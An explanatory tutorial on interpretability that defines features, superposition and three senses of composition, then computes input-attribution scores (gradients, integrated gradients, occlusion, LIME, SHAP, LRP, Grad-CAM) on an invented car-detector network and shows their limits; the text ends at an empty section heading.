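# Finding Composed Concepts Inside Neural Networks, and How Far Input Attribution Can Reach

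## Background: layers, concepts and three questions about a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The function contains many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeated small corrections on many examples. People choose the procedure, but nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out those rules. Some of its methods, known as input attribution, score how much each part of an input mattered to one output. With other methods, researchers examine the numbers that the network computes between input and output, to find out whether any of them stand for things people can name, such as "wheel" or "window" in a network that recognises cars.

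### A network as a chain of layers

A network computes in layers. The input x is h₀, and each layer k applies its own function fₖ to the previous result, giving hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁). The last result is the output. Each hₖ is a vector, or list of numbers, and each number is an activation, the value of one unit, or neuron, for that input.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Each neuron in InceptionV1 takes a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer and passes it through a function called ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A positive weight means the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means it inhibits it. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between layers, a chain of weighted sums would collapse into one weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

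The gradient of an output is a list of slopes, one for each input value. Each slope is how fast the output would change if that value moved slightly and the others stayed fixed. The slopes hold only near the current input. For example, a neuron whose weighted sum is below zero has a slope of zero, even if a larger change in the input would switch it on.

Image networks usually contain convolutional layers. These apply many small grids of weights, for instance 5 by 5, at every position of the image, so each grid responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. The map of activations from one grid is called a channel. When Olah and colleagues write of a "curve detector" neuron, they mean such a channel.

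Transformers, the networks behind current chat assistants, have a different layout. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector per token, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions:

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attn(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLP(h′ₖ)

Attn is the attention block, which moves information between tokens. MLP, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's vector separately. Blocks only add to the stream, so the stream at any layer equals the initial vector plus everything earlier blocks added, and a researcher can split it into one contribution per block. The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, for a fixed input, mostly reweights those contributions.

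### What might carry a concept

Most work on this subject treats a concept as a property people can name, such as "striped" or "Texas". Barez and colleagues use a wider definition, a reusable unit of information that may have no name in any human language. A feature is whatever in the network carries the concept, but papers differ on what counts as one, and this changes what a finding means. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace of a layer's activations, and require further evidence to show that it means anything. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature must both predict the concept and have a causal effect on behaviour. A direction that predicts refusals would already be a feature under the looser definition, but would meet the stricter one only after someone had altered it and seen the refusals change. The looser definition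 is the safer starting point because it doesn't assume that a feature affects behaviour.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the parts of a network that might represent a concept. The simplest is a single neuron, and a researcher can check every neuron in a layer one at a time. Groups of neurons are harder to search because a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ of them, but the list is still finite. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and its value is found by multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding the results. There are infinitely many directions, so finding a useful one takes an extra tool, such as a trained classifier or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions). A subspace spans several directions. If a concept occupies a subspace, classifiers trained on different data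 may each find a different direction inside it, and each direction would be valid but incomplete.

Which candidate makes sense depends partly on where in the network one looks. Inside an MLP block, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which sets individual neurons apart from other directions. No operation in the residual stream singles out its coordinates. Rotating them all and adjusting the weights to match would leave the computation unchanged, so a single coordinate there is no more likely to be meaningful than any other direction.

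Even where neurons have a special status, many are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle quality, they generated images that strongly excite the neuron, and got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

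Polysemantic neurons appear to be the norm in language models. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* collects several results, including an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, fewer than 2%. This figure is not a direct count of polysemantic neurons, because some of the rest may have a single meaning that is hard to state briefly. It does show that labelling neurons one by one yields little.

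The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can let their directions overlap with little interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small ReLU networks trained on artificial data, including a case with five features in two dimensions.

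Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores both. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second. This is exact unless both are present, when h is 0 and both look absent. If each feature appears independently on a fraction p of inputs, this readout recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% for p = 0.05. The best linear readout recovers 50% however small p is. A linear classifier can therefore score poorly on a feature that a nonlinear readout recovers almost perfectly.

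Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each sit on their own neuron and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by two conditions: the features' directions overlap, and a single decoder can still recover all the features to within a stated error. Barez and colleagues regard superposition in large language models as a still unproven hypothesis. The choice of carrier matters either way, because a search restricted to single neurons can miss a concept that the layer holds cleanly along a direction, and labeling neuron 4e:55 "car" overlooks its response to cats.

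### Three senses of composition

Researchers call a network "compositional" in at least three senses, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

In the first, a unit's responses fit a logical formula of simpler concepts. For example, "cat face OR car front OR cat leg" fits the responses of neuron 4e:55 fairly well. The formula describes when the unit is active, but not how the network produces this activity.

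The second sense concerns construction: the weights build a feature out of features in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors of this sort in InceptionV1. Each has strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, laid out along the very curve it detects, and negative weights from those of opposite orientation. They also traced a dog-head detector in which the network keeps heads facing left and heads facing right on separate pathways for three layers, each inhibiting the other, and only then merges them. A jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been easier to build. (The same essay has a car detector built from wheels and windows.)

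Composition can also mean a computation in steps, where the result of one step is used in the next on a particular input. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a language model might first arrive at "Texas" and then use that to get "Austin", or it might have stored a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". Weights that lead from "Texas" to "Austin" make the two-step route possible, but we can't tell from them alone whether the model used it for this question.

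### Two networks with the same outputs

An invented example shows how these senses differ. Two networks score how strongly a picture suggests a car. Each takes three real numbers that measure the evidence for a wheel (a), a side window (b) and a windscreen (c).

Network A first computes m = max(b, c) ("glass") and then outputs min(a, m). Network B first computes p = min(a, b) ("wheel with side window") and q = min(a, c) ("wheel with windscreen"), and then outputs max(p, q).

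ReLU units can build both, because for any two numbers

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y)

A later layer receives only what has passed through ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Passing a number on unchanged therefore takes two units, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The full construction follows.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer units | ReLU(a), ReLU(−a), ReLU(c), ReLU(−c), ReLU(b − c) | ReLU(a), ReLU(−a), ReLU(a − b), ReLU(a − c) |
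| Intermediate results | m = ReLU(c) − ReLU(−c) + ReLU(b − c) | p = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) − ReLU(a − b); q = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) − ReLU(a − c) |
| Second-layer units | ReLU(a), ReLU(−a), ReLU(a − m) | ReLU(q), ReLU(−q), ReLU(p − q) |
| Output | ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) − ReLU(a − m) | ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q) + ReLU(p − q) |

In Network A, the value m represents "glass" as a direction, a weighted combination of three first-layer units. No single neuron represents "glass", so searching the neurons one by one would not find it.

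The two networks give the same output for every input. Swapping b and c changes neither output, so it is enough to check the case where b is at least as large as c. Then m = b, and Network A outputs min(a, b). In Network B, p = min(a, b) is at least as large as q = min(a, c), so Network B outputs p, which is also min(a, b). For example, when a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and c = 0.7, Network A computes m = 0.7, Network B computes p = 0.2 and q = 0.7, and both output 0.7.

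The networks are therefore alike in the first sense of composition, because "wheel AND (side window OR windscreen)" describes the output of each. They differ in the other two senses, since Network A merges the two kinds of glass before adding the wheel, while Network B pairs the wheel with each kind of glass and then merges the pairs. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell the networks apart, however many pictures they try.

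### Three questions and Pearl's ladder

We can ask three questions about either network: which inputs mattered to its output, what it represents internally, and how it combines those representations. These questions follow *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024), which separates explanations of behaviour in terms of inputs from "semantic" interpretation (what a network represents) and "algorithmic" interpretation (what operations it performs on those representations).

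The strength of an answer depends on the evidence for it. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On the first rung, association, a researcher observes that two things occur together. On the second, intervention, the researcher changes one of them and checks whether the other changes. On the third, counterfactuals, the researcher asks whether the outcome of a particular case would have been different if something about that case had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next.

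The worked example is refusal, where a chat model declines a request. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still not compute refusal, because an earlier layer may hold another concept that affects both the activations and the decision. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions, though they may not be the only mechanism. The counterfactual question is which change in activations would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that a user had used to get around refusal.

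Each of the three questions can come up on all three rungs, as the car example shows.

| | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Do pictures with a wheel score higher for "car"? | Does painting out the wheels lower the scores? | Would this picture have scored as high without its wheel? |
| What is represented? | Can a classifier predict "glass" from the first layer? | Does altering the "glass" direction alter the scores? | Would this score have been lower had "glass" been low? |
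| How is it combined? | Do "glass" and the score rise together when a wheel is present? | Does altering "glass" matter only when a wheel is present? | Would this score have survived the loss of the window had "glass" kept its value? |

Most methods are on a lower rung of the causal ladder than the language used to describe them suggests. Joshi and colleagues place probing (training a classifier on activations) on the first rung, and activation patching (replacing an activation with its value from another run) on the second. They argue that most claims worded as counterfactuals are actually interventional, because a true counterfactual needs a model of what else stays fixed. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports.

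The upper two rungs are harder to separate for a neural network than for a patient in a medical trial. A network with no random element can be rerun on exactly the same input with one activation changed, which looks very much like a direct answer to the counterfactual question. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. A counterfactual about a concept is harder to answer than one about an activation, because there may be many ways to set the activations so that "glass" is absent, and these may produce different outputs.

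Their rating of input attribution is also open to dispute. They put the whole family on the first rung, arguing that none of its methods intervenes on the process that generates the data. But some of these methods, including LIME and SHAP, alter the input and run the network again, and in the same paper's list of queries they count a changed input as an intervention. It seems fair to say that such methods intervene only on the input and leave the layers between input and output unexamined.

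## How input attribution methods compute their scores

Let f be the network, x an input made of d parts (pixels, image regions or words), and φᵢ the score that an input attribution method gives part i for one number in the network's output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by technique. Some use gradients, some remove parts of the input and rerun the network, and some fit a linear function to the network's outputs.

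In the car example, both networks compute f(a, b, c) = min(a, max(b, c)), where a, b and c are the evidence for a wheel, a side window and a windscreen. Suppose a picture gives a = 1, b = 0.8 and c = 0.2. The output is min(1, 0.8) = 0.8. With no evidence, (0, 0, 0), the output is 0, so there is 0.8 to divide among the three inputs.

### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient itself:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

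Computing the slope of the output with respect to each input takes one forward pass through the network to get the output and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting at the output. The backward pass gives the slopes for all inputs at once, however many there are. For images, people often plot the absolute values of the slopes as a saliency map.

Each slope measures only the effect of a small change to one part. In the car example, the slopes are (0, 1, 0). A small change to the wheel evidence has no effect because min returns the smaller of its two inputs, which is the glass value of 0.8. A small change to the windscreen has no effect either, because the side window has the larger value and so sets the value for glass.

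Part of an input can matter a great deal to a network's output and still have a gradient of zero. This is usually called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0 even though only x could have raised the output.

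*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common variants. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, which makes image maps less speckled but requires one gradient computation per copy. Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass by also blocking negative signals at each ReLU. The result looks sharper but is no longer the gradient of f.

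Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the input:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This takes almost no extra computation. The score estimates how much the output would fall if the part went to zero, assuming the slope stayed the same throughout. The scores for the car are (0, 0.8, 0), which add up to the output because this function scales with its inputs, so doubling all three doubles the result. Networks with constant terms in their layers generally lack this property. In the saturated example, the score is 2 × 0 = 0, although the output is 1.

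### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients as a way around saturation. The user picks a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of signal, and measures the gradient at many points on the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points, with one gradient computation per point. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the average within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

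The scores satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to the output minus the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Each small step along the line changes the output by the sum, over all inputs, of slope times distance moved. Integrated gradients adds up these products separately for each input, so the scores together equal the whole change in output. Users can check the numerical work by summing the scores. If the sum doesn't match the change, they need more points along the line.

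Each score measures how much of the rise in output came through that part as the whole input faded in from the baseline, with every part moving at a proportional rate. For the saturated network, the score is now 1 rather than 0. For the car, the points on the line are (α, 0.8α, 0.2α), where f = 0.8α. The side window sets the output along the whole line, so the scores are (0, 0.8, 0).

### Choosing a baseline

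Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for image networks and, for text networks, a vector of zeros in place of each word. They advise checking that the network's output at the baseline is near zero, but add that this is not enough. A good baseline should also contain no signal. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" drops to zero. Attributions measured against that photograph would partly reflect its contents.

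A black baseline is not always neutral, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ and so gives any pixel that equals the baseline a score of exactly zero. The black pixels of a tyre therefore get no credit, however much the network relies on them. Alternatives include using the average training image or a blurred copy of the input as the baseline, or averaging the scores over many training examples used as baselines. Sarpong and Commey point out a drawback of the average image, which for ImageNet is a uniform grey that resembles none of the photographs.

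The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose the baseline for the car is (0, 0.8, 0.2), the same picture with only its wheel evidence missing. The output there is 0, as with the all-zero baseline, so the scores must again account for 0.8. Only a changes along the line, and the output's slope with respect to a is 1 until a reaches 0.8 and 0 after that. The scores are now (0.8, 0, 0), and all the credit has moved from the side window to the wheel. Both sets of scores are correct for their baselines, so a heatmap means little unless its caption gives the baseline.

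### Why the wheel scores zero

With an all-zero baseline, the gradient and integrated gradients both give the wheel a score of zero, although removing the wheel takes the output from 0.8 to 0. Neither calculation includes that removal. The gradient covers only tiny changes around a = 1, but the output doesn't change until the wheel evidence falls below 0.8. Integrated gradients covers large changes, but only those in which all three inputs shrink together along a straight line. On that line, the wheel evidence is α and the glass evidence is 0.8α, so the wheel evidence is always larger and the output's slope with respect to it is zero at every point.

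Completeness does not prevent this because it fixes only the total, and (0, 0.8, 0) has the right total. The wheel evidence scores zero because, along a straight path, min gives all the credit to the smaller side. A small change in the inputs can therefore move all the credit to the other side. If the wheel evidence were 0.7 instead of 1, the output would be 0.7 and the scores would be (0.7, 0, 0). A product can split the credit instead. Sarpong and Commey work through f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives one half to each input.

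Sundararajan and colleagues knew of this behaviour. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the full change of 1 to x₁, which they call the critical variable, while an average over orderings assigns half to each input. They regard the preference between these answers as somewhat subjective. The choice depends on what the user needs to know. Someone who wants to raise this picture's score needs to know about the side window, while someone who wants to know which parts the network can't do without also needs to know about the wheel.

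### Removing parts: occlusion and LIME

The direct way to find out whether the wheel was needed is to take it away. Occlusion does this for one part at a time:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

*Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes how Zeiler and Fergus slid a small grey square over a photograph and recorded how far the score for the correct label fell at each position. This takes one run of the network per part, or hundreds per image. In the car example, the wheel scores 0.8, the windscreen scores 0, and the side window scores 0.6 because the windscreen still supplies 0.2 when the side window is covered. The scores add up to 1.4, which is more than the whole output, because the wheel and the side window each get credit for an effect that needs both.

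LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many parts at once, in random combinations. For an image the procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels.
2. Draw random masks z, lists of ones and zeros that say which patches to keep, and grey out the rest.
3. Run the network on each masked image.
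4. Fit a linear function g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ to the outputs, giving more weight to masks that keep the image close to the original.

The fit minimises

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the output for the masked image and π(z) is its weight. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of patches with nonzero scores to some K, ten in one of their image examples, so that a person can read the result. Each φᵢ is then a patch's contribution in the linear function that best imitates the network near this input.

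The car has three parts, so there are eight masks. With missing evidence set to zero, five of them give an output of 0. The other three keep the wheel and side window (0.8), the wheel and windscreen (0.2), and all three parts (0.8). If every mask has equal weight and K imposes no limit, each part's score is the average output with the part minus the average without it. For the wheel this is (0 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8)/4 − 0 = 0.45. The side window gets 0.35 and the windscreen 0.05.

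The scores sum to 0.85 rather than 0.8, and the fitted constant φ₀ is −0.2, so the linear function predicts 0.65 for the full picture. No linear function can reproduce min and max exactly, and the fit need not be exact at the input the user asked about. The scores also depend on the weights. If the weights fall off so steeply that only the full picture and the three masks with one part missing count, the fit passes through those four points, and the scores match those of occlusion, (0.8, 0.6, 0).

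LIME needs no access to the inside of the network, but it has to run the network many times. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a random forest (a model built from many decision trees) with 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds on a laptop, while explaining each prediction of the Inception image network took around 10 minutes. They also note that masks can't express some explanations. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no set of present or absent patches will describe that.

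### SHAP: averaging over orderings

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different way of sharing out an effect from game theory. Start with nothing and add the parts one at a time in some order. Credit each part with the change in output when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. The result is the Shapley value, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the use of such values to explain predictions. The car has six orders:

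| Order of arrival | Wheel | Side window | Windscreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheel, side window, windscreen | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wheel, windscreen, side window | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| side window, wheel, windscreen | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| side window, windscreen, wheel | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| windscreen, wheel, side window | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| windscreen, side window, wheel | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.033 |

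Each row adds up to 0.8, so the averages do too, apart from rounding, and completeness holds. The wheel now has the highest score because it completes the car in most of the orders where it comes late.

An equivalent formula groups the orders by the set S of parts already present when part i arrives. If v(S) is the output with only the parts in S,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

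where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out part i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) compares the Shapley value with occlusion on an invented detector of study rooms, whose output is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. Both methods give the book the 3 it contributes by itself. Occlusion also gives it the full joint effect of 2, while the Shapley value gives it one third of that effect and splits the rest between the desk and the lamp.

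Exact Shapley values need the output for every subset of parts, 2ᵈ in all. This is eight for the car and more than a million for 20 parts. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values with the same linear fit as LIME but with the weights

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where k is the number of parts that the mask keeps and C(d, k) is the number of masks that keep k parts. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full one, so the fit must pass exactly through both. With three parts, the other six masks all have the same weight of 1/3. In the car example, Kernel SHAP is therefore the equal-weight LIME fit with two constraints added, g = 0 for the empty picture and g = 0.8 for the full one. Those constraints are enough to move the scores from (0.45, 0.35, 0.05) to (0.433, 0.333, 0.033).

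SHAP also needs a rule for handling missing parts, and several different rules go by that name. One, used above, sets missing parts to zero as a single baseline. Lundberg and Lee instead define v(S) as the average output over inputs that share the known parts, which accounts for how parts occur together. Most pictures with a side window also contain a wheel, so knowing only the window could give a fairly high expected score. This average is hard to estimate, so the usual shortcut fills in missing parts from random training examples as if the parts were independent. According to Sarpong and Commey, the shortcut and the average agree in general only when the parts really are independent, so anyone reporting SHAP values should state which rule they used.

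### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and passes it back through the layers, dividing it at each unit in proportion to what the unit received. If unit i sends zᵢⱼ = hᵢwᵢⱼ (its activation times the connecting weight) to unit j, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance that unit j has to pass on and k runs over all the units that feed it. A common version adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by numbers near zero. The cost is about that of one gradient. The scores give each input's share of the output under this rule of division, and they change if the user picks another rule.

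In Network A, which computes "glass" (m) before combining it with the wheel, the output is ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − m) = 1 − 0.2. LRP assigns the two units relevances of 1 and −0.2. The second unit's input is 1 − 0.8, so LRP splits its −0.2 proportionally into −1 for the wheel and 0.8 for the glass. The wheel's total is then 1 − 1 = 0, and the 0.8 for glass passes down to the side window. The final scores, (0, 0.8, 0), equal gradient times input. This is true of this rule in any ReLU network without constant terms. LRP computes a score for "glass" along the way, but a heatmap of the inputs doesn't show it.

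DeepLIFT is a related method that passes back differences from a baseline run instead of the output itself.

| Method | Wheel | Side window | Windscreen | Sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | the same |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | about the same |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | usually 20 to 300 gradients |
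| Occlusion | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 | one run per part |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.85 | one run per mask, often thousands |
| SHAP, exact | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.8 | 2ᵈ runs |

### Grad-CAM and the channels it adds together

Grad-CAM instead builds its map from a hidden layer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use the last convolutional layer of an image network, where they expect neurons to respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, while the layer still retains information about position. The computation has three steps.

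First, for each channel k, take the gradient of the class score y with respect to the channel's activation Aᵏ at every position, and average over the Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Then multiply each channel's map by its weight αₖ and add up the maps. Finally, set negative values to zero:

Lᵢⱼ = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ )

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, which is then enlarged to the size of the photograph. Computing it takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer. The map marks the positions of responses from channels that, on average over the image, raise the class score. Its values don't add up to the output, and Bau notes that the averaging step works well in practice but has no theoretical justification.

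A layer like this might well contain separate channels for wheels and windows, and the second step removes the distinction between them. Suppose the wheel channel has weight 0.5 and the window channel 0.25. The map shows 1 where the wheel activation is 2 and the window activation is 0, and also where the wheel activation is 0 and the window activation is 4. These two spots are equally bright on the heatmap, so a viewer can't tell that different channels produced them. If the layer has 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, Grad-CAM reduces 100,352 activations to 196 scores.

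The other two steps also lose information. A channel whose gradient is positive in one half of the image and equally negative in the other gets a weight of zero, so it contributes nothing to the map. The final ReLU then removes every position where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because without it the maps sometimes covered more than the object.

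The products αₖAᵏ are separate before they are summed. A researcher could keep them and list which channels contributed at each position, but the list would contain only channel numbers, and finding out what each channel responds to would take further work.

### Scores for words in language models

The same formulas apply to text, with tokens as the parts. A language model produces one token at a time, so each score refers to one output token, and explaining a whole sentence requires a separate set of scores for each of its tokens. Recent overviews by Zhang and colleagues and by Sarpong and Commey both cover text. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, give more practical detail and describe Inseq, an open-source library that runs most of these methods on models such as GPT-2 and Llama.

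Gradients can only be computed for inputs that vary continuously, and words are discrete. Researchers therefore take the gradient with respect to the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the start of the network, and combine the gradient values for that vector into one score. Integrated gradients uses gradients along a straight line from a baseline embedding to the token's embedding. Points between two embeddings usually don't correspond to any word, which makes this method more of a problem for text than for images. A 2024 variant called UDIG replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to the embeddings of real words.

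Text has no obvious equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for image inputs. Bau Lab lists zero vectors, padding tokens (fillers that carry no text), mask tokens, the average embedding and unrelated text as possible baselines, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

Methods that remove tokens don't need gradients, but they create ungrammatical text, which may affect the output for reasons unrelated to the missing word. One remedy, ReAGent, replaces each token with plausible alternatives suggested by another language model. Removing tokens also takes more computation as the prompt gets longer. Removing them one at a time from a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 runs for a single output token, so people often score whole sentences instead, or only the words they care about.

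Bau Lab recommends gradient methods over LIME and SHAP for transformers, arguing that those two methods assume a locally additive function, which transformers can't represent. This argument is weaker for SHAP than it sounds, because the car function isn't additive either and its Shapley values still add up to the full 0.8. Neither Shapley values nor integrated gradients show that the wheel and the glass work only together.

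Attention weights, which govern how much information each token takes from the others in a given layer, are a tempting shortcut because the model computes them anyway. In a deep network, though, the vector at each position soon mixes information from many tokens, so weights from a late layer don't refer to single input words. Attention rollout tries to correct for this. It averages each layer's table of weights A with the identity matrix I, to represent what a token keeps of its own vector, and multiplies the results across layers:

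(A₁ + I)/2 · (A₂ + I)/2 · … (the order of multiplication follows the layers)

This method takes little compute, but its formula leaves out the MLP blocks. It also leaves out the output token, so it gives the same scores whichever token the user asks about. Sarpong and Commey describe a version of LRP for transformers that starts from a chosen output and passes its score back through both attention and MLP blocks.

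Token scores can be quite informative about a single error. If a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", a high score on "cabinets" suggests that the model matched the verb to the wrong noun. Token scores are less helpful for a question like "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" They might show that "capital" and "Dallas" both mattered to the answer "Austin". But "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so no input attribution method can give it a score, even if the model used it.

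## What can be proved about input attribution

Although "Texas" gets no score of its own, one might still hope to work out, from the scores of the words in the prompt, whether the model went through it on its way to "Austin". For most of the methods above, a short argument shows that this can't work:

1. The scores depend only on the function from input to output, and not on how the network computes it.
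2. Two networks can compute the same function with different intermediate concepts.
3. Two such networks get the same scores for every input, so the scores can't show which concepts either of them uses.

### Same function, same scores

Sundararajan and colleagues call this dependence on the function alone implementation invariance. Gradients have this property because a function's slope doesn't depend on how the function is computed. Backpropagation goes through the hidden layers, but by the chain rule it gives the slope of the whole function. Integrated gradients adds up gradients, so it has the property too. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP use only the network's outputs on altered inputs, so with the same masks and the same values for missing parts, they return the same scores for any two networks whose outputs agree. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*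 (2023) adds SmoothGrad to the methods with this property.

In practice, a small exception arises only when the input to some ReLU unit is exactly zero. ReLU's slope is undefined there, and most software uses 0. If a network represents x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the software computes a gradient of 0 at x = 0, although the function equals x and has a slope of 1.

Network A computes "glass" and Network B doesn't, yet their outputs agree on every input. Integrated gradients therefore returns (0, 0.8, 0) for both, and exact SHAP returns (0.433, 0.333, 0.033) for both. Collecting more heatmaps doesn't help, because even the gradient at every possible input would determine only the function, up to a constant, and both networks compute the same function.

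Sundararajan and colleagues required implementation invariance because they thought attributions should not depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights training settles on. A network often has more weights than it needs, so different weights can compute the same function. The requirement makes sense if the aim is to credit the inputs for an output, but it discards the differences that someone looking for intermediate concepts wants to find. They acknowledge in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

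### What the axioms leave open

Implementation invariance is one of several axioms, or properties that Sundararajan and colleagues thought any attribution method should have. They argued from axioms because they found no experiment that could show whether an odd heatmap came from a bad method, a misbehaving network or unnatural test images. They also wanted completeness and a score of zero for any input the function ignores. Their linearity axiom requires that if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

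A 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, originally about sharing the cost of a project, shows that the methods that meet all these conditions are the path methods, which add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients uses the straight path. Other paths can divide the credit differently. The wheel gets the full 0.8 if the path raises the two kinds of glass evidence first and the wheel evidence last, but the side window gets all of it if the path raises the wheel evidence first and the side window evidence second. Averages over several paths also meet the conditions, and SHAP with a single baseline is the average over all paths that change one input at a time.

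Sundararajan and colleagues choose among the paths by adding a symmetry condition, which requires that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. They prove that the straight path is the only single path that always meets this condition. SHAP's average over paths also meets it, so the axioms still allow at least two answers for the car.

They also require that if the picture and the baseline differ in only one input and produce different outputs, that input gets a nonzero score. The wheel's score of zero doesn't violate this rule, because all three inputs differ from an all-zero baseline. If only the wheel evidence is missing from the baseline, the rule applies, and integrated gradients gives the wheel a score of 0.8.

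### Methods that use the hidden layers

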